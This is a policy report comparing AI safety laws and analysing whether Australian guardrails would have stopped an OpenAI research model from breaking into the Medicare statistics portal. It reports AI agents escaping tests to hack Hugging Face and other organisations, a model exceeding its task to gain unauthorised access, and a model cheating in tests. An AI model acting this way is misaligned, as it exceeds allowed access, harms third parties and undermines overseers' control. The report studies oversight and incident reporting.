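The European Commission calls technical discussions with companies its "first tool of choice" and keeps formal powers for cases where discussions are not enough. Such a case may have arisen before those powers took effect. In July, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken out of a test and hacked Hugging Face. Anthropic disclosed that a Claude model had reached the internet during testing and attacked three organisations. Foo reports in *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* that the Commission was in talks with both companies by 31 July.

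On 24 August the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information. They were titled "Simple request for information", but Mätzler found them less simple than that suggested (*Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). The requests went to more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia, according to *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026). Developers of models with systemic risk got extra questions about Article 55.

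In September a spokesman for the Commission reminded developers that it could recall models in extreme cases. This was the first time the Commission had publicly raised a recall in connection with specific incidents, according to *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026). OpenAI and Anthropic had already volunteered some documents about the break-outs. The AI Office found them insufficient and sent formal requests, according to a Euronews report cited in *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026).

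In November the Commission asked the companies how many incidents there had been, where the EU was affected and what they had changed since, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026). Stanciuc (2026) reported in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* that formal proceedings could open in December or January. As of 6 December, however, the Commission said it had only sent questions and was assessing the replies.

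The Act may not support the Commission's position. Its definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they go on the market. If a model escapes from a test before its release, its developer can argue that the Act did not yet apply to it, and several lawyers have made a similar argument. But Article 55 covers systemic risks that stem from a model's *development* as well as from its sale or use, and that word seems to have no purpose if nothing before release counts. A court may have to decide whether the Act applies before release.

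The AI Office also has limited capacity. Only 40 of its 140 staff work on AI safety, according to Agence Europe. In a report cited by Lawfare, the think tank Pour Demain recommends at least 160 staff by 2030 for supervising general-purpose models alone. The companies being supervised know far more about their own models than the office does, and can pay staff much better.

### California enforces companies' own promises

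California's *SB 53*, which the state legislature passed in 2025, has applied since January 2026 to developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations. Most of its duties fall on those with yearly revenue above US$500 million. These larger developers must write and publish their own safety framework and follow it. With each new frontier model, they must also publish a report that includes a summary of their assessment of catastrophic risk.

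Large developers must regularly send the state an assessment of catastrophic risk from using their models internally, as the law firm O'Melveny explains. This duty covers models that are never released to the public. The Australian guardrails had no clear equivalent.

A company that breaks its own framework can face a civil penalty of up to US$1 million per violation, according to an analysis for the California Legislature. This gives the company's promises some legal force, but it also gives the company a reason to promise less. In February 2026 a watchdog group, the Midas Project, alleged that OpenAI had released GPT-5.3-Codex without the safeguards that OpenAI's framework required for a model so capable of hacking. The dispute was partly over whether the framework's wording was clear. The group's founder, Tyler Johnston, told Fortune (2026) that the alleged breach was embarrassing because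 the law requires so little. The attorney general's office said it was committed to enforcing state law.

Developers must report a critical safety incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. The definition of such an incident is narrow. Loss of control over a model, for instance, counts only if it causes death or bodily injury. According to the California State Assembly, late changes to the bill limited some categories to incidents that cause actual harm and cut the maximum penalty from US$10 million to US$1 million.

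When OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, California's law did not require OpenAI to tell anyone. OpenAI disclosed the hack anyway and now supports a tougher version of the law, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. A law that requires companies to report injuries but not break-outs is like one that requires airlines to report crashes but not near misses. Aviation regulators collect reports of near misses because they are much more common than crashes and often have the same causes.

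### New York drops a ban on unsafe releases

New York's RAISE Act began as a stricter bill. The version that the state legislature passed in June 2025 would have forbidden large developers to release a frontier model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, although courts would have had to decide what counted as unreasonable. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill in December 2025 on condition that the legislature rewrite it to resemble California's law, and the rewrite removed the ban.

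The amended law still requires developers to publish a safety framework and to report safety incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California. A new office in the state's financial regulator will oversee the law. The maximum penalty is US$1 million for a first violation and US$3 million for later ones. The amendments delayed the duties until 1 January 2027, so there is no record of compliance to judge, although the Hoover Institution counts the law among those that took effect in 2026.

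### Washington's unwritten licence

The US federal government has no equivalent law, yet it has interfered more directly with releases than any of the states. In June 2026 an executive order called for a "voluntary framework" under which companies would give the government access to their top models up to 30 days before release. The order expressly creates no licensing requirement. On 12 June, however, the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which Anthropic restored on 1 July. OpenAI limited the first release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request.

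An October 2026 analysis in Lawfare, *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, describes the result as licensing in practice. That seems fair, since a company that has seen a competitor lose its best products for nearly three weeks is unlikely to treat a request as optional.

These events show that a government can stop a release quickly. They are poor evidence that stopping one reduced any risk, because the administration has refused to release information about its framework. Developers can't design models to meet unpublished criteria, and without them outsiders can't tell whether officials are responding to danger or to something else, such as a political quarrel.

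### South Korea's broad law and small fines

South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since 22 January 2026, resembles Australia's ten guardrails more closely than the American laws do, because it covers both powerful models and particular uses. Companies must tell users when a product uses generative AI and label its output. High-impact systems, such as those used in hiring and lending, need risk management and human oversight. If a model is trained with more than 10^26 operations and meets certain other conditions, its developer must assess and reduce risks throughout the model's life and have a system for dealing with safety incidents.

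The maximum fine is 30 million won, or about US$20,000, and the government promised not to impose fines for at least the first year. If a developer skips its risk assessment, the ministry must first order it to correct the violation, and can fine it only if it ignores the order. Bad publicity is probably a greater threat than the fine to a company that spends billions on training.

Canada has no such law. Its Artificial Intelligence and Data Act was a bill that lapsed when the parliamentary session ended in January 2025. The Australian department adapted its definition of general-purpose AI from that bill.

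### The regimes compared

| | EU AI Act | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act (from 2027) | US federal practice | South Korea AI Basic Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | All general-purpose models; more duties above 10^25 operations or by designation | Developers above 10^26 operations; most duties only above US$500 million revenue | Large frontier developers, on a similar test | The most capable models; no published criteria | Models above 10^26 operations that meet further conditions; also generative AI and high-impact uses |
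| Testing | Required for systemic-risk models, including adversarial tests | Company publishes its own approach and must follow it | Similar to California | Government access up to 30 days before release, nominally voluntary | Risk assessment throughout the model's life |
| Outside checks | Commission can test models; Code expects outside evaluators in most cases | Company discloses any use of outside evaluators | Similar to California | Government assessment | Ministry can investigate |
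| Incident reporting | Without undue delay; the Code sets deadlines | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours | No published duty | Company needs a system for handling incidents |
| Power to stop a release | Commission can request restriction, withdrawal or recall | None | None; dropped from the original bill | Export controls, used in June 2026 | Ministry can order a company to stop or correct a violation |
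| Maximum penalty | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | US$1 million per violation | US$1 million, then US$3 million | Depends on export-control law | 30 million won (about US$20,000) |

A company with US$10 billion in yearly turnover that broke each law once could be fined up to US$300 million in the EU, US$1 million in California and US$20,000 in South Korea. The Californian maximum is about an hour of the company's turnover. Only the EU's maximum is comparable to the profit from releasing a model a month early.

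### More documents

Companies have produced documents in response to these laws, but it is less clear how much the laws added. Twelve companies published or updated frontier safety frameworks in 2025, before California required any company to have one. The law may have mattered most for any company that was considering dropping its framework, because it can no longer do so.

The frameworks are also weak. In *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), Lily Stelling and colleagues scored 12 of them against 65 criteria based on risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The scores ranged from 8% to 35%. A company that adopted the best practice among the 12 for each criterion would have scored only 52%. Almost none of the companies put a number on how much risk they would tolerate. California enforces whatever framework a company has written, so a developer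 could comply fully with one that scores 8%.

The EU's duty to summarise training data had a slow start as well. In January 2026, Digital Watch's *AI firms fall short of EU transparency rules on training data* reported that Hugging Face and other open-source developers had published detailed summaries, while leading commercial developers had given only broad descriptions. The Commission could not yet fine anyone, and companies had a grace period. (Models already on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.)

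The average score in the Foundation Model Transparency Index fell in the year the EU AI Act's duties began. Most of the documentation the Act requires goes to regulators and business customers, and the index doesn't count what they receive. Regulators may now know much more than the public does, so the lower score doesn't prove that the Act failed.

However, it may not know whether what it has received is true. Uuk describes an open letter in which several civil society groups, researchers and members of the European Parliament warn EU leaders that the Act's most demanding duties rest on developers' own declarations. They want the EU to be able to verify claims about computing power and test results. The Commission has the legal power to test models, and its detailed rules for doing so took effect on 10 August 2026, but it has not yet published the results of any such test.

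### Incident reports and delayed releases

Nobody outside government knows how many incidents companies have reported. California exempts the reports from its public records law, according to the California Legislature, and will publish only anonymised totals, starting in 2027. The EU also treats the reports it receives as confidential. This is reasonable, since a report may describe a security flaw that nobody has fixed. The Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* notes that it is unclear what consequences California's reports will have.

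The best-known incidents of 2026 became public because the companies disclosed them. Nobody can count the incidents that companies did not disclose, so these voluntary disclosures do not show that reporting laws are unnecessary.

Several companies have delayed or limited releases, though mostly by choice. Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview in April, and Z.ai held back GLM-5.3's weights because of the hacking risk. No safety regulator had ordered either company to act. They may have been careful because they expected regulation or because they didn't want their model used to shut down a hospital, but the public record doesn't show which.

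The EU may have found it easier to get access to models because its regulator would soon be able to demand it. In the spring of 2026 Anthropic declined an invitation to discuss Mythos with members of the European Parliament and the EU's cybersecurity agency, reportedly because it came at short notice. According to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, a Commission spokesman responded that once the AI Office had its powers in August, it would ensure it got access if needed. Anthropic offered the cybersecurity agency access before August, though it also had commercial reasons to cooperate.

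### Why a fall in risk is hard to see

Suppose the world has an average of four serious break-outs a year, and a new law really does halve that number. Rare, independent events roughly follow the Poisson distribution, in which the chance of seeing exactly k events when the average is m is e^(−m) × m^k / k!. With a true average of two, the chance of seeing four or more in a year is

1 − e^(−2) × (1 + 2 + 2 + 4/3) ≈ 14%

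So in about one year in seven, an effective law would seem to have achieved nothing. If the law were useless and the average stayed at four, the chance of seeing two or fewer would be

e^(−4) × (1 + 4 + 8) ≈ 24%

A law with no effect would still appear, by chance, to have halved the problem in almost one year in four. The EU has been enforcing its rules for four months. Counting incidents can't show whether a law prevents harms that might happen once in 20 years, such as a pandemic that someone started with a model's help.

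The average will change over time too. Models are becoming more capable and companies are running more agents, so break-outs could become more common even if a law prevents half of them. A reporting duty also raises the number of known incidents, even if the actual number stays the same, because regulators learn of cases that companies used to keep quiet. A good law could easily make the statistics look worse in its first years.

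Researchers would normally measure a law's effect by comparing companies that have to obey it with similar ones that don't. But the leading American developers all sell in Europe and California, so most are subject to the laws of both. Chinese developers differ from them in too many other ways to make a good control group.

Measurements taken before and after a law are easier to get, but they also can't show on their own that the law caused a change. The time the UK AI Security Institute needed to break models' safeguards on biological weapons rose sharply before any regulator could enforce the AI Act's rules on such models. If the institute had taken the same two measurements before and after enforcement began in August 2026, the Commission might well have attributed the rise to the Act.

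Signing the Code doesn't obviously predict behaviour either. Google signed all three chapters, but in Gray Swan's tests one of Google's models cheated even more often than xAI's model, and xAI signed only the safety chapter. The Code is not mainly about cheating on office tasks, so this is weak evidence, but it suggests that a regulator would learn more from testing each model than from checking who has signed.

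Regular testing would be the most practical way to get better evidence of what these laws achieve. A regulator could pay an outside laboratory to measure the same things every few months, such as how long an expert needs to break a model's safeguards, and publish the results for each company. If results improved faster for duties the regulator enforced than for those it didn't, the law would probably be part of the reason. Neither the AI Act nor SB 53 requires anyone to take such regular measurements.

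## Would the guardrails have prevented the Medicare portal breach?

The ten guardrails probably would not have prevented the breach. OpenAI was apparently still training the model that broke into the Medicare statistics portal in June 2026, and the guardrails' main checks would not have been due until the model was about to go on the market. The six duties that the government announced in November fit the case better, which is unsurprising because they were written five months after the breach. But even these would have stopped the break-in only if a regulator had read them as requiring OpenAI to keep unfinished models off the open internet.

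### A question about skin medicines

OpenAI had given the model a harmless task. It asked the model to find out how much the government spends per person on medicines for skin conditions in communities in Victoria, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Notified Services Australia Months After Medicare Portal Access* (2026). The model struggled to find the published figures and went beyond the task.

Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs what happened from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that a minister tabled in Parliament in November. The model first tried to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, a government statistics agency, and failed. At around 4 or 5 am on 19 June in Canberra (still 18 June in California, so both dates are reported), it turned to the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service, a website with figures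 on Australia's public health insurance scheme. The model found a weakness that let it in without an account or password and retrieved public and non-public files.

The direct harm was small. Albanese said the model obtained no personal details, and the deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, said the data was aggregated and had since become public, according to EconoTimes. The portal is also separate from the systems that handle Medicare claims and payments.

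OpenAI's account of whether the model accessed credentials, such as passwords, seems to have changed. In its first email to the government, OpenAI said its review had found no evidence that the model had done so. By October, according to EconoTimes, OpenAI said the model had obtained credentials. A law on incident reports should therefore require companies to correct their first report as they learn more.

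The model was not on sale. The Straits Times' *Australia to adopt ‘mandatory’ AI safeguards* (2026) calls it a prototype in training, EconoTimes calls it a research model, and Information Age describes an internal agent without the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models. OpenAI found the breach while reviewing "billions of agent evaluation and training runs", so the breach could in principle have happened during a test. If so, it was not a test of hacking, unlike the July test from which OpenAI's agents escaped and attacked Hugging Face.

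OpenAI says it has since blocked live internet access in the affected research environments and expanded its monitoring. Its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, apologised to a parliamentary committee on 6 October. He said the company would now report such incidents immediately and had an "immediate intervention" system for agents capable of unauthorised actions, according to White in *OpenAI outlines updated safety measures in response to Australia Medicare portal breach*. Blocking internet access is the most convincing of these changes, because a model without a connection can't reach a government website. It could still fail, because the agents in July escaped an environment that OpenAI had meant to be closed.

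### Where the three months went

The tabled documents make it possible to divide the delay into three periods.

| Australian dates | Who knew | Days |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June to 12 August | Nobody, as far as the documents show | 54 |
| 12 August to 10 September | OpenAI, whose security team had recorded the breach by 12 August | 29 |
| 10 to 19 September | Services Australia, which runs Medicare, had OpenAI's email, but the Prime Minister's office had not heard | 9 |

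A duty to report incidents would have removed only part of the delay, because a company can't report a breach it hasn't noticed. If OpenAI had faced a 72-hour deadline like New York's, starting on 12 August, the government would have heard by 15 August, 26 days earlier than it did but still 57 days after the breach.

The first period was the longest and may have mattered most. OpenAI discovered the June breach only because the Hugging Face attack in July led it to look back through its records. If an alarm had gone off in June, OpenAI would have had some warning before that attack. The alarm would have had to be automatic, because one person spending ten seconds on the transcript of each of a billion runs would need more than 300 years.

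The government also added to the delay. OpenAI sent its email at 2.42 am to an inbox for security tips from the public, which Services Australia checks once a day. Staff saw it almost 36 hours later and confirmed the weakness on 15 September. The Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet's inquiry into the breach, *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI‑driven cyber incident*, found the timing and method of OpenAI's notice inadequate. It also found that the government's procedures suit attacks by malicious hackers but were not designed to recognise something this new.

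Kwon explained that people at OpenAI saw the breach as a technical matter and wanted to contact technical staff. The mistake is understandable, and the law could prevent it at little expense by naming the office that must receive such reports and requiring someone to be on duty there at night.

### The ten guardrails, one by one

The table is this report's own analysis of what would have changed if the ten guardrails had been law in June 2026 and OpenAI had complied with all of them.

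| Guardrail | Would it have applied to this model? | Would it have made the breach less likely? | Would it have revealed the breach sooner? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Accountability | Probably, because it covers the whole company | Slightly | Slightly: a named person might have called the right official |
| 2. Risk management | Arguably, because it covers a system's whole life | Yes, if OpenAI had listed break-outs during training as a risk | Possibly, if OpenAI had searched its logs for new risks |
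| 3. Data and security | In part | No: it protects the model from outsiders, not outsiders from the model | No |
| 4. Testing and monitoring | Not yet: the tests are due before sale | Only if tests of earlier models had exposed the same behaviour | No: the monitoring starts after release |
| 5. Human oversight | Only if internal use counts as deployment | Possibly, if someone could have stopped the run in time | Possibly |
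| 6. Notices and labels | No: the public was not using the model | No | No |
| 7. Complaints | Only if internal use counts as deployment | No | No: Services Australia didn't know it had anything to complain about |
| 8. Information sharing | No: OpenAI had not supplied the model to anyone | No | No: deployers report to the developer, which here was OpenAI |
| 9. Records and disclosure | Possibly, if the training run was large enough | No | Hardly: officials could have demanded records, but had no reason to ask |
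| 10. Conformity assessment | Not yet | No | No |

Although OpenAI is an American company, Australia could have made compliance with the guardrails a condition of selling ChatGPT there, wherever OpenAI trained its models. The larger obstacle is that the guardrails mostly apply to products being prepared for market, and this model was not yet a product.

Guardrail 2 had the best chance of preventing the breach, although it focuses on what a developer's clients might do, and the only user here was OpenAI itself. The risk was foreseeable, as PM&C describes incidents of this kind as "warnings months ago". If OpenAI had listed the risk, it could have given the model a saved copy of some public websites instead of a live connection. But guardrail 2 would have left the choice of measures to OpenAI, which might well have decided that a research model working on a question about skin medicines needed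 no special precautions.

Guardrail 4 would probably have failed even if its deadline had been earlier. A standard test of hacking ability might have shown that the model could break into a website, but not that it would do so when someone asked about public spending. To discover that, testers would have had to give it many dull tasks, including some that were impossible to finish honestly, and watch what it did.

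None of the guardrails would have repaired the portal. The model got in through a weakness that a human attacker could have used, shortly after it had failed to get into another agency. The documents don't explain why it failed there, but better security is one possible reason. PM&C recommends replacing old technology and connecting fewer government systems to the internet, which would help protect against human attackers as well as models.

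### A plan that came too early

Albanese announced mandatory Australian Standards for AI in a speech at the University of Sydney on 15 July, 26 days after the breach and about four weeks before OpenAI recorded it. White & Case's *Australian AI Update* (2026) calls this a reversal of a policy that had relied on voluntary instruments since 2019. A new Office of AI in the prime minister's department will draft the standards, according to Information Age's *Govt to introduce AI data centre laws in policy pivot*.

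Little in the July plan would have kept a prototype out of the Medicare portal. Its most detailed commitments were for data centres, whose operators would have to pay for new power supplies and grid connections, and put more energy into the grid than they take out. *From Principles to Power Points* (Mansour, Thomas and colleagues, 2026) lists what the government had not yet settled, including how the standards would treat high-risk uses, who would enforce them and how they would fit with the earlier guardrails.

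### Eighteen recommendations

Albanese disclosed the breach on 24 September and set up a task force. On 10 November the government released and accepted all 18 of the rapid review's recommendations, but several of them commit it only to considering a measure. EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026) points out that the review creates no new duty. The recommendation on mandatory, time-limited incident reports, for example, does not specify a deadline.

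The "failure to prevent" offence is also only an option. According to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), it would apply if a company responsible for developing a model that "engages in harmful conduct" failed to take reasonable steps to prevent the harm. Another option is criminal penalties for the worst breaches of regulation.

The Medicare case would be an uncertain first prosecution. OpenAI could argue that nobody was harmed because the statistics were aggregated and are now public. A prosecutor could reply that breaking into a government computer is harmful conduct whatever the computer contains, and that giving a model internet access without the usual safeguards was not reasonable. The argument about safeguards is stronger against any company that does the same thing now. Tony Burke, the minister for cybersecurity, said that nobody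 should be able to argue that they "didn't know the computer was loaded".

The review combines such threats with a good deal of cooperation. It recommends that the government exchange staff with frontier developers and encourage them to set up research and training in Australia, partly to gain leverage over them. This is reasonable, since developers know most about what their models can do. But developers can also gain leverage over the government. OpenAI is helping to build a huge data centre outside Sydney, and a government that wants the investment may hesitate to fine the company.

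### The same test for the six duties

On the day it released the recommendations, the government also announced six duties, separate from the review's proposals, for frontier companies that want to operate in Australia. In this report's assessment, if these duties had been in force in June, their effect on the breach would have depended on details the government has yet to write.

1. **Security controls during development and deployment.** This duty would have applied to an unfinished model, and it is the one most likely to have prevented the breach. But "security" often means keeping thieves away from a model. The rules would also have to cover keeping the model away from everyone else's computers.
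2. **Managing serious risks.** The duty might have led OpenAI to restrict the model's access to the internet. OpenAI might also have judged that a research task about medicine spending posed no serious risk.
3. **Independent evaluation.** An evaluation just before release would have come too late. Tests of an earlier model might have revealed a tendency to go around obstacles, but only if the testers had removed its safeguards, as OpenAI had for its research. An expert quoted by Scimex, a science news service, made a similar point about the July attack, arguing that an agent may behave very differently if its tools, access or safeguards change.
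4. **Rapid incident reports.** These would not have kept the model out. They could have brought the news forward by up to 29 days, provided that the duty covered models in training.
5. **A published safety framework.** This would have done little by itself, although outsiders could have asked why OpenAI's framework allowed unfinished models onto the internet.
6. **Keeping up with revised standards.** This could not have stopped the first breach. After it, the regulator could have required every frontier company to isolate models in training, without waiting for a new Act.

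The first duty could therefore have prevented the breach and the fourth could have shortened the silence afterwards, while the ten guardrails contain no clear equivalent of either. Part of this advantage comes from hindsight, because the department wrote the guardrails almost two years before the breach, whereas the six duties were written with a particular agent in mind. The next incident may be one that neither list anticipates.

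The 54 days before OpenAI noticed are still a weakness. If a company must report every incident within hours but has no duty to look for incidents, it has a reason not to look very hard. The regulator should therefore treat automatic monitoring of agents in training as one of the required security controls.

### What the newer design gains and drops

The six duties apply to far fewer companies than the ten guardrails would have, but they begin earlier, involve outside evaluators and have a dedicated regulator.

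| What happens | Ten guardrails of 2024 | Six duties of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| A frontier company's prototype breaks into a website | No specific duty to contain it or tell the government | Security controls apply, and the company must report quickly |
| A spy copies a frontier model's weights | Developer needs "appropriate" cybersecurity | Security controls apply, to a standard not yet set |
| A hospital's AI screener wrongly rejects Mei, the nurse | Hospital must tell her that it used AI and let her complain | None, unless the fault counts as a serious risk of the model inside |
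| A man makes a fake nude of a colleague with a small company's app | Company must use lawful training data, try to label the image and accept complaints | None |

The newer design is better for the first two cases but close to useless for the last two. Because it covers only a handful of companies, a regulator could get to know them well, whereas applying ten duties to thousands of developers would have spread its staff thinly. The smaller scope also exempts the student with the recipe model.

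But smaller or less advanced models can do damage too. The tool behind the attacks on South Korean banks ran on a model from DeepSeek, which may not count as a frontier company under the Australian definition. A developer with no business in Australia might also fall outside duties that apply only to companies wanting to operate there, even if its agent broke into the Medicare portal.

The government is dealing separately with the problems of the people in the last two rows. Henry Fraser, of the Queensland University of Technology's law school, lists the priorities that a group of ministers announced in July. They include a digital duty of care, further privacy reform, safety at work, consumer risks such as surveillance pricing (setting a customer's price from personal data), and a framework for automated decisions by government. The framework might help someone wrongly refused a benefit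 by a government department, but not a nurse rejected by a private hospital.

Splitting the work makes some sense, because containing a prototype and hearing a job applicant's complaint take different skills. But it also means several laws must pass before Australia has everything promised in the 2024 list. And because a fault in a frontier model may cause a job application to be rejected, the new regulator would need a way to receive complaints made to other agencies.

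### The parliamentary committee

Parliament set up the Joint Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence in August, before anyone in government knew of the breach. On 12 October it sent Albanese early advice. According to Xinhua's *Australian inquiry calls for independent safety checks of AI companies* (2026), the committee recommended placing independent experts inside leading AI companies to report safety findings and incidents.

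Such an expert might have done more about the 29 days than any deadline, because someone independent would have known what OpenAI's security team knew. The committee also wanted companies to give security agencies early access to new models as a condition of training them in Australia. This condition wouldn't cover models trained abroad.

The final report followed in late November, with more than 40 recommendations. It supports an AI safety regulator and a permanent parliamentary committee to oversee AI, according to Dynamic Business' *Parliament wants Australia to go its own way on AI*. Much of it deals with other matters, such as paying creators whose work trains AI models, consulting staff before AI arrives in a workplace and helping small businesses. It also backs data centres and the training of frontier models in Australia, with conditions on the companies training them, as Telecompaper's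 *Australian AI committee backs data centre investment and local compute* reports.

Critics found the committee too gentle with the companies. Toby Walsh, a professor of AI at the University of New South Wales, called it disappointing that members had not asked Kwon harder questions. The deputy chair, Senator Jonathon Duniam, then demanded to know why Walsh had not supplied any (Brookes, 2026, *Toby Walsh bruises some egos at AI committee hearing*). An accusation that the government had vetted the October letter also cast doubt on the committee's independence (The Queenslander, 2026, *‘Political’ concerns after AI inquiry’s letter vetted*).

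The companies object to different things. Kwon told the committee that OpenAI would support mandatory reports of incidents like the one in June. Anthropic's representative, Jeffrey Bleich, resisted on copyright, saying it would be "technically impossible" to reach agreements for everything used in training. Other technology firms called the final report a solid start if the government acts on it, according to Dynamic Business' *Data, deepfakes and skills gaps*. The government has not published a cost estimate for the six duties, so nobody can yet judge whether they would be too expensive.

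The government wants its AI Safety Institute to carry out the independent assessments. The Australian Computer Society, which represents technology workers, asked where the institute would find assessors and how anyone would know that they were capable. Assessors could have helped in June only if they were able to recognise a break-out in a training log.

### Announced, not passed

None of the duties is law yet, and neither are the committee's recommendations. Some headlines give the impression that the new regime already exists. For example, the title of White's article on the November announcement describes Australia as "rolling out" a regulator, but the measures in the article are proposals.

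In July the government expected to introduce legislation for the Australian Standards in early 2027. When it added the six duties in November, it promised further consultation but gave no date for a bill. On 1 December Information Age still reported that the legislation was planned for 2027. The government must also decide how soon after passage the duties would begin, and a frontier company may train several more prototypes before the duties take effect.

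## Would existing law or stronger measures do better?

With a few amendments, existing Australian law could probably deal with a biased hiring tool as well as the ten guardrails would. Existing law does much less about a model that helps someone attack a hospital's computers, because most of that law applies to businesses that use AI rather than the companies that develop it. Measures stronger than the guardrails could reduce this second risk, but each has a serious weakness, and there are few good estimates of their cost.

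### Three ways to write the law

In 2024 the Department of Industry, Science and Resources asked which of three kinds of law should make the guardrails binding.

The government could amend existing laws one sector at a time, for example by adding testing duties to medical device law and complaint procedures to lending law. Businesses already know these laws, and the government could learn from one sector before moving to the next. But regulators might write the same guardrail in different ways, or delay it because they lack money or technical staff.

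Under framework legislation, a single Act would define high-risk AI and list the guardrails. The guardrails would have no force until other laws referred to them. The wording would be consistent, but existing regulators would enforce the guardrails with whatever powers they already had.

An AI Act would impose the duties directly and have its own regulator. It could exempt sectors where existing law was already adequate, as Canada's lapsed bill would have done for medical devices. However, it could duplicate existing rules, and setting up the regulator would take time.

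| Kind of law | Would it reach a hospital that screens résumés with AI? | Would it reach the developer of the model inside? |
|---|---|---|
| Amended sector laws | Yes, after someone amends the right law | Only where a sector law already covers developers |
| Framework legislation | Yes, after another law refers to it | Same limit |
| AI Act | Yes | Yes |

The last column matters most for general-purpose AI. Most sector laws barely regulate how OpenAI trains a model, because OpenAI is not a bank, a hospital or an employer of the people its model screens.

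Respondents disagreed about which option to choose. CHOICE wanted a stand-alone Act. Reddy, Ouyang and colleagues, in *Response to proposals paper on introducing mandatory guardrails for AI*, preferred framework legislation, with some amendments to existing laws in the near term. ITIF, an American think tank, argued in *Comments to the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources* (2024) that the government should first define what it wanted to achieve in each sector, and base its rules on evidence of risk instead of public fear.

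### The Productivity Commission's case for waiting

The Productivity Commission, the government's independent economic adviser, made the most influential argument for doing less. Its interim report of August 2025 recommended pausing all work on the guardrails, according to Allens' *Harnessing AI and data through a new regulatory blueprint* (2025). Its final report, *Harnessing data and digital technology* (2025), followed in December.

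The argument for relying on existing law is that most harms from AI are old harms that have become easier to cause. People committed fraud and discriminated against job applicants long before ChatGPT, and laws already forbid both. On this view, each government agency should first do a "gap analysis" to check whether the laws it administers cover what people now do with AI. If they don't, the government should amend them in wording that applies to any technology, and write a law specifically about AI only if that fails.

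The 2024 law on sexual deepfakes shows how Parliament can close a gap in existing law. AI had made such images easy to produce, so Parliament made it a crime to share sexual images of people without their consent, whether the images are real or fake. Other gaps are smaller. For example, a Treasury review found that the definition of "manufacturer" in consumer law may need amending to make clear who is responsible when several companies contribute to an AI product.

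The Productivity Commission objected to making the guardrails mandatory because they didn't account for what existing law already does. It also objected that they would class some general-purpose models as high-risk by default, possibly including common tools such as ChatGPT, and that they would regulate processes instead of outcomes, so they wouldn't directly prevent harm.

The last objection is the strongest. The one about common tools is weaker, because wide use makes a model's flaws more serious. The report also notes that many large organisations already follow similar practices, which makes a legal duty less necessary for them but also cheaper to comply with.

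The government released its National AI Plan on 2 December 2025, between the two reports. In it, the Department of Industry, Science and Resources made existing laws the foundation for dealing with AI and left enforcement to existing regulators. A new AI Safety Institute would test models, share what it learned and hear from regulators about gaps in the law. The Plan's chapter on safety doesn't mention the ten guardrails, but it says the government "will not hesitate to intervene" if more regulation is needed, which made the reversal in 2026 easier to explain.

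### Where the A$116 billion comes from

The Productivity Commission estimates that AI could add A$116 billion to Australia's economy, and warns in the same chapter that Australia could miss out on AI's benefits if regulation is burdensome. The A$116 billion is not an estimate of what the guardrails would cost.

The calculation adapts a method from the economist Daron Acemoglu. It assumes that AI could help with 20% of the tasks people do at work, and that using it would be profitable for 70% of those, so businesses would adopt it for 14% of all tasks. On those tasks, it assumes an average productivity gain of 16.4%:

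0.14 × 0.164 ≈ 2.3%

This is the gain in multifactor productivity, or output for a given amount of labour and equipment together. Dividing it by labour's share of national income, 53%, gives a gain in output per worker of about 4.3%. Australia's yearly output was A$2.67 trillion, so one year's output would be roughly A$116 billion larger once the whole gain had arrived, which the report expects to take a decade.

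The result depends heavily on the 70% assumption. Acemoglu assumed 23%, based on the cost of automating visual tasks in 2022, and his overall estimate of about 0.5% would be worth only A$26 billion. The Productivity Commission has good reasons for its higher figure, such as the falling cost of computing, but it calls the result a "back of the envelope estimate".

The estimate doesn't compare Australia with and without guardrails. It also doesn't subtract the cost of any harm from AI, such as a cyberattack that closes a hospital. Calculating the output lost to guardrails would require an estimate of how much they would reduce adoption. On the report's assumptions, each percentage point below 70% adoption would cost about A$1.7 billion a year (116 ÷ 70). Nobody knows whether the guardrails would have lowered adoption by ten points or not at all, and they might even have raised it by making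 people trust AI more.

### The reply from academics and lawyers

Critics objected to pausing work on the guardrails until gap analyses were complete, though few objected to the analyses themselves. The Human Technology Institute's *Submission to the Productivity Commission* (2025) recommended a quick, high-level analysis alongside the work on the guardrails. The Law Council of Australia's *Harnessing data and digital technology* opposed a comprehensive AI Act, but it also opposed the pause because the technology was changing so fast. The Policymaker's *Making AI safe, responsible and productive for Australia* argued that delay could expose people to significant harm.

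The ARC Centre of Excellence for Automated Decision-Making and Society told the Productivity Commission that AI systems and their supply chains are so complex and opaque that applying any existing law to them is extremely difficult. On this view, the guardrails would make existing laws work. For example, a rejected job applicant can't use discrimination law without evidence, which the guardrails on notices and records would help to supply.

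The Productivity Commission replied that this is true of some laws but not all, and that guardrails designed before the analyses could not have taken account of the rest of the law. That is reasonable for hospitals and banks, which already have many rules that guardrails could duplicate. But the analyses are slow. The medicines regulator's analysis, which the Commission recommends as a model, looked mainly at a single Act and ended by proposing more consultation during 2025 and 2026.

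The method could also easily have missed models still in training, such as the one that broke into the Medicare portal. It searches agency by agency and starts each analysis from a particular use of AI, but no agency was responsible for those models.

### A biased screener and a dangerous model

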